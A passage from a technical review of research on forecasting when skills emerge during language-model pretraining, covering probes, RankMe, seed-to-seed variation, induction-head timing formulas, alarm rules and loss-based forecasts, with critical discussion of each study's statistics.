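The last row is the most informative because it covers pairs of tasks whose order changes with model size, which a fixed ranking by difficulty can't get right at both sizes. For example, a network of one size might learn addition before modular arithmetic, and a larger one might do the opposite. RankMe predicted the direction of such reversals in only 26% of cases, which is worse than chance. It could score this low without being misleading about timing if it mostly reflects the task and ranks tasks similarly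 at every size, since it would then rarely predict a reversal at all.

Thirteen other geometric quantities and variants did no better as general early warning signs. None changed before the skill appeared in more than 69% of cases at every network size.

The dates also differ between the two versions. The smallest network learns middle-level addition at step 7,500 in the earlier version and at step 5,700 in the later one, presumably because Billa trained it again. For parity in the 25-million-parameter network, the date moves from step 100 to step 2,500. Some of the reversals between sizes could therefore be differences between runs, which no measure of task difficulty could be expected to predict.

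### The Pythia results

The two versions reach different conclusions about Pythia. The collapse and recovery also appeared in Pythia, but the earlier version found no consistent per-task precursor. RankMe moved after the score in the 160-million-parameter model, and results were mixed in the 410-million-parameter model. Billa also examined 17 checkpoints of the 2.8-billion-parameter model between steps 50,000 and 80,000. Its arithmetic improved markedly at about step 65,000, but RankMe for arithmetic just continued a general decline.

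He suggested at the time that a precursor appears only when the test examples resemble the training data, as they did in his small networks. The Pythia tests used only 16 to 200 examples each.

The later version offers a different explanation, that the Pythia tests were too easy. It uses 72 checkpoints of the 2.8-billion-parameter model and adds a hard logical deduction task, on which the model reached 50% accuracy only at step 143,000, the end of the run. On this task, RankMe changed about 49,000 steps (about 103 billion tokens at Pythia's batch size) before the skill appeared. On the easy benchmarks, there was still no gap between the change in RankMe and the skill.

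A lead of that size would be very useful if it were reliable, but it comes from one task in one model, and Billa identified it afterwards. It is weak evidence for a precursor in natural pretraining, and not yet a way to forecast the skill. Someone watching RankMe during the run would also have needed to know which changes mattered and how long after them to expect the skill.

### Reading the answer before the model gives it

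A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a piece of information from a network's hidden states. Billa trained one for each task at every checkpoint to predict the correct next token of the answer. He used 80% of his 200 examples for training and the rest for testing. For all eight tasks, the probe was more accurate than the network before the skill appeared. He calls this hidden learning, meaning that the network already represents the answer but can't yet produce it.

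The standard objection is that the probe may have learned the task itself. A hidden state contains the question in some form, and a classifier trained on enough questions and answers can learn to work out the answer from it. In the earlier version, Billa trained the same probes on networks at step 0, when their weights were still random, and this baseline shows that the concern is serious.

| Task, smallest network | Probe accuracy at step 0 | Change by the last checkpoint before the skill |
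|---|---|---|
| Comparing two numbers | 0.96 | −0.02 |
| Parity | 0.87 | +0.02 |
| Modular arithmetic | 0.63 | +0.06 |
| Addition | 0.47 | +0.18 |
| Multiplication | 0.39 | +0.20 |

The probe compared two numbers with 96% accuracy when reading a random network, so that ability must have come from the probe. The high score for parity may simply come from memorisation, since four bits allow only 16 different inputs and some test examples are probably repeats of training examples.

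The change from step 0 is therefore the relevant measure, and for addition and multiplication it is large enough to take seriously. The network may have begun to compute sums, or it may only have begun to represent the input digits more cleanly, leaving the probe to add them. Testing the probe on number combinations absent from its training data would help to distinguish these explanations. A better test would be to alter the hidden state in the direction the probe relies on and check whether the network's answer changes as predicted. If it doesn't, the network isn't using that information, even if the probe can extract it.

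Exact-match scoring probably also exaggerates the probe's lead, because the probe only has to get one token right at a time, while the network has to get the whole answer right. Some of the "hidden" knowledge would be visible in the network's own next-token accuracy, without a probe.

When researchers average a probe's probability for the right answer over only the questions a model still gets wrong, the average can fall even as the model's information about the answers grows. Suppose the model gets five questions wrong, and the probe gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on three of them and 0.1 on the other two, for an average of 0.28. By the next checkpoint, the probability on the first three has risen to 0.5 and the model answers them correctly, so they leave the sample. The average falls to 0.1, although the probability did not fall on any question. Researchers can avoid this by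 choosing the questions in advance and keeping them all in the sample after the model gets them right.

Even a probe that passes every control shows only what a checkpoint currently represents. Predicting when the skill will appear also requires knowing how long networks usually take to go from representing an answer to giving it. In Billa's hard tasks, the average gain before the skill appeared was 0.14 in the smallest network and 0.07 in the 85-million-parameter one, so a threshold set on small models would probably be wrong for larger ones.

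### A common order of skills

If models acquire skills in a fixed order, a forecaster could also use the most recently acquired skills to predict which should come next. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order is fixed, using 53 simple tasks and 38 composite tasks that combine them. For example, one simple task is to turn "run" into "running", and the composite built on it is to turn "run" into "RUNNING". They tested ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters from the OLMo, Pythia and LLM360 projects, and counted a skill as acquired at the first checkpoint where accuracy exceeded 80%.

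Copying and simple questions about who a pronoun refers to came early, followed by changes of case, then word endings, then translation, and finally a long tail of harder and composite tasks. The rank correlation between two models' orders ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81 (1 would be an identical order). The order was similar even between models trained on quite different data. Amber, trained mainly on natural language, and Crystal, trained with much more code, had a correlation of 0.87.

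Composites usually came after their parts. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite appeared no earlier than either part. In 19 it came before one of them, and in three it came before both. All three involved the task of giving a word's first letter. A composite can't depend on an ability the model lacks, so presumably the tests of the parts sometimes missed an ability the model had, or the model reached the answer another way.

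The correlations between models dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues dated each task by when a model reached a fraction of its own best score rather than an absolute threshold. This is another reason to prefer an absolute threshold.

The correlation of 0.81 is also less precise than it looks. The tasks range from copying to multistep reasoning, so much of the agreement may come from the same coarse division between easy and hard that accounted for Billa's 93%. Tasks that a model never learned were all dated just after the last checkpoint, so two models that both failed on them would appear to agree about their order. The checkpoints were also sparse. The paper reports a spacing of roughly 20 billion tokens, but about 20 checkpoints over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart.

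Still, this order is the most promising basis for a forecast among the studies here. It uses only ordinary test scores, and it could be tested on a new model by writing down which tasks it should learn next and waiting to see whether it does. Liu and colleagues propose using the order to tell whether a model is ahead of or behind schedule. They haven't used it to forecast when a skill will appear, and the order alone isn't enough for that because the absolute timing varies between models.

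They do predict whole learning curves, but not ahead of time. For each task they computed a function vector, an average of the model's internal activity over prompts that it answered correctly. They then left out one composite task and estimated its curve from the others:

estimated score at step t = Σⱼ wⱼ × (score on task j at step t).

The weights wⱼ depend on how similar the function vectors are, so tasks that the model handles in similar ways count for more. The average R² between the estimated and actual curves ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across models. R² was 0.99 for translating a French word into English and capitalising it, but 0.51 for the same task from English into French.

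Every score on the right-hand side comes from step t, so the method estimates a missing test result at a checkpoint where the other results are known. It doesn't predict results at step t + 1. It also needs prompts that the model answered correctly, so the function vector can't be extracted from a checkpoint that never succeeds at the task. The researchers left out tasks whose scores barely changed during training, mostly composites that involve spelling words backwards, on which the models usually scored zero throughout. This is reasonable for comparing curves, but it removes the cases that would have revealed false alarms.

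R² can also make these estimates look better than they are. Here it is a squared correlation, so it can be high when a predicted curve has the right shape but is too high or too low. When the estimates for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model used only simple tasks, R² rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86, but the average error in accuracy more than doubled, from 0.10 to 0.24. An error that large can easily shift the step at which a curve crosses 80%.

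### Estimating a score without running the test

Testing a checkpoint on problems that require written answers is slow. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the result without generating any text. The probe is a small transformer that reads the model's hidden states, layer by layer, as the model processes a question, and outputs the probability that the model would answer correctly. To train the probe, the researchers had the model answer each training question eight times and used the share of correct answers as the target.

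The researchers tested the probe on 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 checkpoints and six benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random question the model usually gets right than to a random one it usually gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. The probe averaged 0.79, while a linear probe and a method based on the model's loss both averaged 0.58. It was best on one set of programming problems (0.92) and worst on MMLU (0.67). With the probe, an evaluation took about three minutes instead of 47.

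A probe trained at step 200,000 scored 0.76 on that checkpoint and 0.75 on the final one. Results on Apertus were similar. The probe needs the hidden states of the checkpoint it is assessing, so that checkpoint must already exist. Reusing the probe therefore saves a developer time but gives no advance warning, although Liu and colleagues describe it as forecasting the performance of future checkpoints.

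It isn't clear how much of the model's progress the probe detects, either. Some questions are easier than others for any model, and a probe that had learned only to recognise easy questions would get a good AUROC at every checkpoint. A test with damaged models points in this direction. The researchers added random noise to the weights of one checkpoint:

| Checkpoint at step 800,000 | Actual average score | Probe's estimate |
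|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.498 | 0.516 |
| Moderate noise | 0.459 | 0.504 |
| Strong noise | 0.292 | 0.456 |

Strong noise lowered the score by 0.21 but the estimate by only 0.06. AUROC fell only from 0.79 to 0.76 because the probe could still rank the questions. Estimating when a skill emerges depends on the average level, however, and a method that misses most of a sudden fall may also miss most of a sudden rise.

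If the model fails every question at a checkpoint, all the training targets for such a probe are zero, and it has nothing to learn from. To use the probe before a skill appears, researchers would have to train it on a different model that already has the skill, or on a later checkpoint of the same model. The experiments started at step 200,000, when the model could already answer some questions in every benchmark, so the researchers could train a probe.

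## Differences between training runs, and a forecast made for each run

Two training runs that differ only in their random seeds can acquire a skill at different times, and sometimes one of them never acquires it. The seed sets the starting weights and often the order of the data. The timing also depends on choices the developer makes before training, such as the batch size. A forecast based only on those choices gives the same date for every seed.

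### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers to add long numbers, using 200 seeds at each size. They trained the networks on problems with up to 35 digits and tested them on problems with 40. None of the smallest networks could solve the longer problems. At many larger sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that mostly solved them and one that mostly failed.

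Because the failures score close to zero, the average at a given size is roughly

average score ≈ (share of runs that succeed) × (average score of the runs that succeed).

Both factors generally rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success once enough runs succeeded. Researchers usually train one model per size and so tend to see the most common result, which makes a gradual change in the odds look like a sudden gain in ability. One change really was abrupt, as single-layer networks never succeeded at any width, but highly successful runs appeared at three layers.

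Zhao and colleagues also looked for this split in language models. Training many models from scratch would have cost too much, so they started from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, then trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each proportion of MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies scored near 0%. With 10%, the copies split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% or above. With more than 20%, all scored around chance or better.

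The models in the low group scored near 0%, far below chance, because they had failed to learn to answer in the multiple-choice format. All 80 copies started with the same lower layers, so they probably didn't differ much in what they knew about the 57 subjects. Whether a model learned the answer format was mostly luck, but someone who saw only the scores could easily have mistaken this for a difference in knowledge. The split also appeared in the loss on the answers, so the pass-or-fail scoring hadn't created it, though that loss depends on the format too.

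The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model showed no such failures at 10%. The researchers attribute this to its size, but they also trained it for five passes through the data, compared with two for the smaller model.

The split can also come from two rules that fit the training data equally well. In another experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main auxiliary verb works for this sentence. On longer sentences where the two rules give different answers, some seeds scored near 100% and others near 0%, although all had seen the same kind of data. A forecaster would need to estimate the probability that a run ever learns the intended rule and, if it does, when.

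### The same skill in ten Pythia runs

These experiments compare models at the end of training, so they give no emergence dates. *PolyPythias* (2025) made dates available for many seeds by adding 45 runs to the Pythia suite, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. The runs differ in both data order and starting weights. Training was largely stable across seeds.

Individual skills varied more between seeds. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, models trained with different seeds learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers at different steps or not at all. Baherwani and colleagues found similar variation on three more tasks. One was to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Even at about the size of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, most models lacked this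 skill.

In *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly*, his own account of the work, Baherwani notes that he used fewer seeds than Zhao and colleagues. Ten seeds are too few to rule out occasional failures. All ten models with 160 million parameters learned the number task, but if a quarter of all such runs failed, ten out of ten would still succeed about 5% of the time.

Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that had a skill with the checkpoint just before it, to find out what changes when the skill appears. They ran a prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded each head's attention pattern. Then they ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, replacing one head's pattern at a time with its pattern from the later checkpoint. Finally, they replaced the patterns of the 16 heads that had raised the probability of the correct answer most, all at once. This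 recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance, so the earlier checkpoint already had most of what it needed except the right attention patterns.

Some recovery was to be expected, because the researchers chose the heads for their effect on that prompt. A check with several prompts strengthens the evidence. In the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of heads for two prompts of the same task overlapped by 23% on average, against about 5% for randomly chosen heads, which suggests a partly shared mechanism.

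An artificial task shows why the timing might depend on luck. A network is given 16 random bits and must produce 16 more, each of which depends on three of the originals, without being told which three. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped whenever the network found the right bits for another output. Networks with different seeds found them in different orders and at different times. When Baherwani and colleagues biased the attention heads towards the correct bits, the network learned the whole task almost at once. So most of the waiting time went into finding the right bits, and the calculation was easy to learn once they were found.

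These findings explain the skill's emergence but can't be used to forecast it. The attention patterns changed in the same interval between checkpoints as the skill, and the forcing experiment needs a checkpoint that already has the skill.

### Predicting induction from the training setup

Induction turns out to be much more regular. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes and context lengths (the number of tokens in each training sequence). They tracked the induction score, described earlier, and dated the start of its rise. The number of training steps before that point, U, follows the formula

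U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62),

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C the context length. Larger values of either give the model more text per step and bring induction forward in steps. Each step also uses more tokens, however, and the total number of tokens needed goes up.

| Change | Steps needed | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size doubled | 23% fewer | 55% more |
| Context length doubled | 35% fewer | 30% more |

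Model size made no detectable difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. This result and the finding that larger Pythia models acquire skills earlier can both be true, because the two papers measure different events. Aoyama and colleagues date the first clear rise in a single head's score, while Baherwani and colleagues date the point when the model's top prediction becomes correct on a particular prompt. A small model could start forming induction heads as early as a large one and still take much longer to copy a difficult sequence.

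The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. This overstates the formula's accuracy somewhat, because both counts are numbers of steps multiplied by the same batch size and context length, and because the formula was fitted to the same 35 models. A fairer test in the paper's appendix fits the formula to 28 models and predicts the other seven. The formula still did very well across five such splits, explaining between 77% and 93% of the variation in the logarithm of the date.

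For Pythia's batch size and context length, the formula predicts that induction rises at about step 410. Howe measured an induction score of only 0.019 at step 512, so the rise came at least 25% later than predicted. Aoyama and colleagues expected induction to have appeared before the first public OLMo checkpoint, at about 4 billion tokens, but Howe found that copying in the first generation of OLMo was still below his threshold at 8 billion. Their criteria differ, though in Pythia both measures jumped between the same two checkpoints. The formula has no term for the learning rate and is based on GPT-2 models that all used the same one, so it may not apply to runs with another learning-rate schedule.

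The training text also determines whether induction appears at all. The paper uses two measures, frequency and reliability. Take the sequence A B C D E F A B E F. Four of its ten tokens have occurred before, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four, the second A and the second E, precede the same token as they did the first time, so the reliability is 0.5. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on text with different combinations of the two and found a fairly clear boundary:

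reliability needed ≈ 0.156 × frequency^−0.378.

At a frequency of 0.1, the boundary lies at a reliability of about 0.37. When reliability was 0.1, induction never appeared, no matter how often tokens recurred. It also did not appear in ordinary text when the context length was 16 tokens or less, because such short passages rarely contain a repeated pair.

Longer contexts can delay some attention-based skills. *The emergence of sparse attention*, a 2025 paper by Zucchet and colleagues, also finds power laws for when a skill emerges, in small transformers trained on an artificial task. But in its test of recalling paired items, the skill emerged later when contexts were longer. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that longer contexts add both distractors and repetitions, and that the distractors matter more in that test while the repetitions matter more in ordinary text. A formula for one skill may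 therefore be wrong about whether longer contexts speed up or delay another.

The formula gives every seed of a setup the same date. Aoyama and colleagues trained three seeds for each of six setups. If their published figures are base-10 logarithms, which fits the formula, the average date ranged from about 810 to 20,300 steps across setups, and the standard deviation between seeds of the same setup was between 2% and 16%. For induction, the setup therefore accounts for most of the variation, and a forecast for an individual run can only help predict the rest.

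### Scoring a forecast

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* tries to predict this remaining variation. Howe's single-author preprint, dated July 2026, covers only induction in its language-model half. Its forecasting tests use small networks trained on artificial languages.

In Howe's scheme, a forecaster monitors the measurements from a run and may raise one alarm. Suppose it raises the alarm at step 5,500 with a predicted interval of steps 6,325 to 6,625, and the skill appears at step 6,500. The lead time is 1,000 steps, and the interval covers the event. Coverage is the share of runs whose interval contains the step at which the skill appears, so 90% intervals should have about 90% coverage. An alarm raised after the skill appears has no lead time, and a run in which the skill appears without any alarm is a miss.

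Counting false alarms requires runs in which the skill never appears. A run that stopped too early can't be used, because an alarm there may have been correct. Howe therefore makes blocked runs, in which the skill cannot form, either by removing from the data whatever the network would need to learn the skill or by using a network that can't carry out the procedure the skill requires.

He developed these rules on 466 runs of grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but starts to handle new ones only much later. One forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 steps. It gave no advance warning when Howe changed the training procedure, because the change disturbed the measurements that kept false alarms down. Another method seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms on new runs, and Howe concluded that it had mostly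 been detecting which training procedure he had used.

### Forecasts for thirty runs

For the main experiment, Howe trained 45 small transformers on an artificial language in which each token influences the next and some passages repeat. The distance between repetitions varies, so a network can't succeed by copying from a fixed number of tokens back. Thirty of the networks had two layers and differed only in their seeds. The other 15 were blocked runs. Ten used the same language without repetitions, and five had only one layer, which is too few for the two-step mechanism of induction.

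The alarm goes off when a first-layer head gives the previous token an attention score of at least 0.10. Induction relies on this previous-token head. The skill counts as present when copy advantage is at least 2 nats at two consecutive evaluations.

All 30 networks acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the alarm came before emergence in every run. The rank correlation between the alarm step and the emergence step was 0.977. The median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the time to emergence, and the shortest was 825 steps.

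A much simpler rule, which signals emergence when the training loss falls to a set value, also reached a correlation of 0.977. Howe chose that value with hindsight to give the rule its best chance. Its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it was 25 steps late. The loss fell because the network was already acquiring induction. Howe had planned to compare the rules by correlation alone and reports that this was a mistake, since a rule can rank the runs perfectly by detecting the skill as it emerges. The timing of small early gains in copying was almost uncorrelated with the emergence date (−0.03).

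Howe used the first 15 seeds to calibrate an interval for the forecast. He added 975 steps to each alarm and set the interval's width by how far the results missed when the capability actually emerged. With so few calibration runs, the standard version of this method has to use the largest miss to reach 90% coverage. The intervals were 300 steps wide and covered all 15 remaining seeds.

None of the 15 blocked runs raised a false alarm. In the ten without repetitions, the previous-token score never went above 0.061. Howe reports that he had wrongly predicted that the head would form anyway and that the simple rule would fail. But ten runs are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, so Howe's word for the rule, "certified", is too strong. If the true rate were 26%, ten blocked runs would still produce no false alarms about 5% of the time.

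### Blind tests and a language built to break the rule

Howe then held the rule fixed and tested it on new runs. In the first blind test, he made the network wider and the repetitions less frequent, and the intervals covered all ten emergence dates. In the second, he generated a new artificial language, and the intervals covered nine of ten. Each test also included three blocked runs, with no false alarms. Even with ten out of ten covered, true coverage could be as low as about 75%. The changes were also modest, and the first two tests happened not to alter the pace of training much, which turned out to matter.

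There were no false alarms in these languages because the next token depends only on the current one, except where a passage repeats, so a previous-token head is useful only for copying. Howe built another language in which the next token also depends on the token before the current one. There, a previous-token head helps with ordinary prediction, so it should form even in networks that can never learn induction. The head did form in these networks, and the simple rule raised a false alarm in all ten blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400.

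Natural language resembles this second kind. Knowing whether "going" or "next" came before "to" makes the word after "to" easier to guess. The false-alarm result from the first language is therefore weak evidence about real text, and the ten failures are probably the better guide.

Howe had already specified a combined rule as a fix, which raises an alarm only when the previous-token score is high and copying has begun to improve at the same evaluation. This rule gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs of the new language or in the ten runs of the old language without repetitions. In ten normal runs of the new language, the alarms came in exactly the same order as the capability emerged, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

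It isn't clear why the combined rule predicts the timing of the event so well. In the new language, the previous-token head forms early for other reasons, so the improvement in copying presumably determines when the combined rule triggers. But in the first language, the timing of that improvement was useless for predicting the event. Perhaps early copying means something different in the two languages, but ten seeds of one language aren't enough to settle it.

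A more realistic test could use natural text with a context length of 16 tokens, where Aoyama and colleagues found that induction doesn't form. A previous-token head would still help with prediction there, so such runs would show whether the combined rule avoids falsely forecasting induction on real language.

### From a fixed delay to a proportion

The rule of adding 975 steps worked only while the pace of training stayed about the same. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between alarm and emergence grew by a factor of 2.27. Halving the batch size stretched it by 2.35. He then looked back over 80 runs from all his experiments and found that the alarm usually came at about 84% of the time to emergence. The forecast therefore became

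emergence date ≈ 1.19 × alarm step.

The proportion ranged from 0.74 to 0.90, with the middle half of runs between 0.825 and 0.865. Howe used the combined alarm for the runs in the new language. He had found the pattern after the fact, so he fixed an interval of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step and tested it on runs with a new learning rate. The interval contained all five emergence dates, and new blocked runs produced no false alarms.

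This test was easy to pass. The interval's limits, 1.11 and 1.36, are almost exactly the extremes from the 80 earlier runs, so it included every case he had seen. In the five new runs, the true multiplier stayed between 1.16 and 1.23. Even if the interval contained the true multiplier in only 55% of runs, it would still contain all five about one time in twenty.

Howe doesn't know why the proportion is near 0.84. He tentatively suggests that different things the network could learn compete for its weight updates, which would slow the precursor and the skill together.

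### Comparison with a constant guess

The value of these forecasts depends on how much they improve on predictions made without looking inside the network. For the original 30 runs, a developer who had seen a few complete runs could guess the same interval for every new one. The table compares that guess with Howe's two rules for an alarm at step 5,500.

| Forecast | When available | Interval | Width |
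|---|---|---|---|
| Range of the 30 earlier runs | Before training | 5,650 to 7,400 | 1,750 steps |
| Alarm plus 975, give or take 150 | Step 5,500 | 6,325 to 6,625 | 300 steps |
| 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm | Step 5,500 | 6,105 to 7,480 | 1,375 steps |

The fixed delay narrows the range by a factor of almost six, so the developer does learn something about the individual run from the alarm. But the constant guess was quite good too. Its midpoint, step 6,525, is within 12% of the latest date and 16% of the earliest, and it is available thousands of steps sooner. Howe had required in advance that the latest date be at least 1.3 times the earliest, and the actual ratio was 1.31.

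The proportional interval is only about a fifth narrower than the constant guess, so it loses most of the advantage in forecasting an individual run. It is meant for cases where the settings have changed and the old dates no longer apply. The obvious alternative in those cases is a formula such as the one by Aoyama and colleagues, which predicts a date before training begins. Howe correctly treats that formula as a baseline that can't distinguish between seeds, but he doesn't compare its errors with the proportional rule's across different setups. That comparison would show how much the alarm improves the forecast in a new setup.

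A developer could narrow the proportional interval by training several complete runs with the new settings and measuring the multiplier, but by then they would also know the usual emergence date for those settings. This approach isn't realistic for a very large model, which is usually trained only once.

Unusually, Howe lists his failed predictions, including four that met conditions he had set in advance for abandoning an approach. He also says he published every plan before collecting the data, but the plans are only in his own code repository, where no outside body checked them or would have noticed an experiment he left out. Another group could repeat the work fairly cheaply, because he trained everything on a single consumer graphics card. Until someone does, the results show only that per-run forecasting is possible for one simple skill whose precursor researchers already knew.

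### What the public checkpoints can test

The public models support the order of events, since copying did not come first in any suite. In the Pythia readings that Howe quotes, the previous-token score had reached 0.37 at step 512, while the induction score was still near zero. The OLMo checkpoints show the same intermediate state. At 8 billion tokens, the first-generation model had a previous-token score of 0.43 and a copy advantage of 0.71 nats, below the threshold of 2. OLMo 2 had a previous-token score of 0.22 at 1 billion tokens and no copying ability.

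This doesn't test the proportional rule, because the checkpoints are too far apart. If a Pythia model acquired induction at step 900, the alarm should have come at about step 760, but there are no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000.

Extending the warning by predicting the precursor itself may also be difficult. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) follows individual attention heads through 22 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 and 410 million parameters. In a preregistered test, the researchers couldn't reliably tell from the heads' weights which one would become the previous-token head. This rules out one way of looking for an earlier signal, though measuring the whole network might still reveal one.

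Howe goes further and claims that public suites cannot test forecasts for individual runs because they contain just one run per setup, but *PolyPythias* now provides ten runs at each of five Pythia sizes. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tested nine seeds of the 14-million-parameter model at all 154 checkpoints, partly to see whether attention heads that help with ambiguous words arise at similar times. Studying timing across repeated runs is therefore practical, at least for small models.

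For induction the claim still holds in practice, since both the alarm and the event fall between the checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000. But if the same proportion applied to a skill that emerged at step 20,000, the alarm would come near step 16,800, three checkpoints earlier. The tasks of Baherwani and colleagues are obvious candidates for a test, because the step at which the skill emerges varies between seeds and some runs never succeed. The failed runs would provide some evidence about false alarms, though weaker evidence than runs in which the skill was blocked, because a failed run might have acquired the skill with more training. A researcher would first need a precursor for the skill. The task of completing a sentence with "Mary" looks promising, since earlier work has identified attention heads that carry it out in GPT-2 small. The researcher could set an alarm rule on five seeds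 of a Pythia model, publish it, and then test it on the other five.

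## Forecasting by fine-tuning early checkpoints

Howe's forecasts relied on a known precursor, and *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* acknowledges that most capabilities of concern lack one. Snell and colleagues' method doesn't need a precursor. They fine-tune checkpoints that still score at chance, measure how much earlier the score starts to rise, and extrapolate to the point where it would rise without fine-tuning. They express their forecasts in pretraining loss, not training steps.

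### Loss as a clock

Step counts are hard to compare between runs. A step covers more text when the batch is larger, and a large model usually learns more than a small one from the same text. Pretraining loss avoids both problems because it measures how well the model predicts text.

The main evidence that loss can measure training progress comes from Du and colleagues. Besides the three long runs described earlier, they trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. They plotted scores on 12 English and Chinese tests against loss, and on each test the points for different model sizes fell largely on one curve. When they plotted scores from the long runs against training compute instead, the model sizes followed separate curves on most tests. So a small model trained for a long time and a large model trained briefly tend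 to score about the same if their losses match.

Published results for Pythia and for Meta's LLaMA models show the same pattern, except that early in training, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model did worse than smaller models with the same loss. Du and colleagues suspect that smoothing in the published curves caused this.

There is less evidence for loss thresholds. All 28 smaller models stayed near chance on MMLU, C-Eval and the two sets of word problems, so the loss threshold of about 2.2 on these tests is based only on the three long runs. Pythia and LLaMA can't be used to confirm it because the largest Pythia model never rises above chance on MMLU, and Meta did not release LLaMA's intermediate checkpoints.

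Du and colleagues define an ability as emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. For models trained on the same amount of data, a standard formula relates loss to the number of parameters N:

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where L∞ is the loss that would remain even in an infinitely large model, and N₀ and α are constants fitted to the data. If the ability appears at a loss of η, the smallest model that has it is of size

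N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

Within a single run, the equivalent is to find the step at which the loss curve crosses η. Developers can predict loss curves fairly well, so if they knew the threshold, they could predict when the capability would emerge. But a forecaster has to estimate the threshold from models that haven't crossed it yet, and Du and colleagues found theirs from models that already had.

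### When equal losses don't mean equal ability

The loss value of 2.2 applies only to the text and tokenizer that Du and colleagues used, because some text is easier to predict and a tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces leaves more to predict at each token. Du and colleagues suggest measuring every model's loss on the same public text and correcting for vocabulary. For example, bits per byte divides the total loss on a text, in bits, by the text's length in bytes.

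With this measure, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that models of different sizes, trained with different strategies for expanding the data, fall on a single curve relating loss to benchmark performance. On hard benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the paper scores models by the probability they give the reference answer, because accuracy was close to chance. The result supports using loss to track gradual progress, but doesn't show the loss at which accuracy starts to rise.

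Changing the pretraining data can change the relationship between validation loss and task performance. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that two series of models with the same architecture but different training data performed differently on tasks at the same validation loss. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) also finds that the pretraining data is the key factor in how one loss translates into another. Two setups with similar losses on the same pretraining data had similar losses on many downstream tests.

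Snell and colleagues ran into this problem with OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of LLaMA with two versions trained on different data. They compared the versions by their loss on C4, a public collection of web text. Version 1 began to improve on MMLU at a C4 loss of 2.226 and version 2 at 2.318, so version 2 needed less skill at predicting web text before its MMLU score rose. They attribute this to better training data, but the versions also have different tokenizers. If the C4 loss is an average per token, the tokenizers may explain some of the gap.

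Pretraining loss also doesn't fully predict how a model will respond to fine-tuning. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, a pretraining setting that shrinks the weights slightly at each step. For a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a weight decay of 0.6 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 1.0 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. With 140 tokens per parameter, the best values were 0.1 for pretraining loss and 0.3 for fine-tuning. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) also say it is unclear how well perplexity, the exponential of the loss, predicts performance among models of the same size.

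Comparing checkpoints by loss is safer within one run than across runs, because the weight decay and tokenizer normally stay the same within a run. Mid-training is an exception because the data changes. A drop in training loss then may only mean that the new text is easier to predict, so the forecaster needs to measure loss on a fixed test text. Even then, question-and-answer data could raise a benchmark score while the loss on general text hardly changes.

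### From fine-tuned scores to a few-shot forecast

Snell and colleagues begin with several checkpoints that score at chance when prompted with only a few solved examples. They fine-tune copies of each checkpoint on different amounts of data from the task, then plot each copy's score against the pretraining loss of the checkpoint it came from.

The fine-tuned copies also stay at a floor until some loss and then improve, but they leave the floor at a higher loss, which means earlier in pretraining. More fine-tuning data moves this point earlier still. For each amount of data, Snell and colleagues describe the curve as

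Perf = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

L is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, and E is the bend, the loss at which the score starts to rise. While L is above E, the score stays at the floor B. Below E, the score rises by A for each nat that the loss falls. The fit uses a straight line because its purpose was to locate the bend, not to predict how high the score would eventually rise.

The bend depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

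E(D) = k (log D)^a + C,

where k, a and C are constants to be estimated and log is the natural logarithm. The researchers can't observe a bend directly, so they insert the second formula into the first and fit all the constants at once to the scores. They give more weight to results from small amounts of data because these are closest to the case they want to predict. To get the forecast, they set D to the number of solved examples in the few-shot prompt.

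In an invented example, k = 0.1, a = 0.8 and C = 1.9. The floor is 25% and A is 50 percentage points per nat.

| Examples (D) | Bend, in nats | Score of a checkpoint at L = 2.3 | Score of a checkpoint at L = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.49 | 34.5% | 44.5% |
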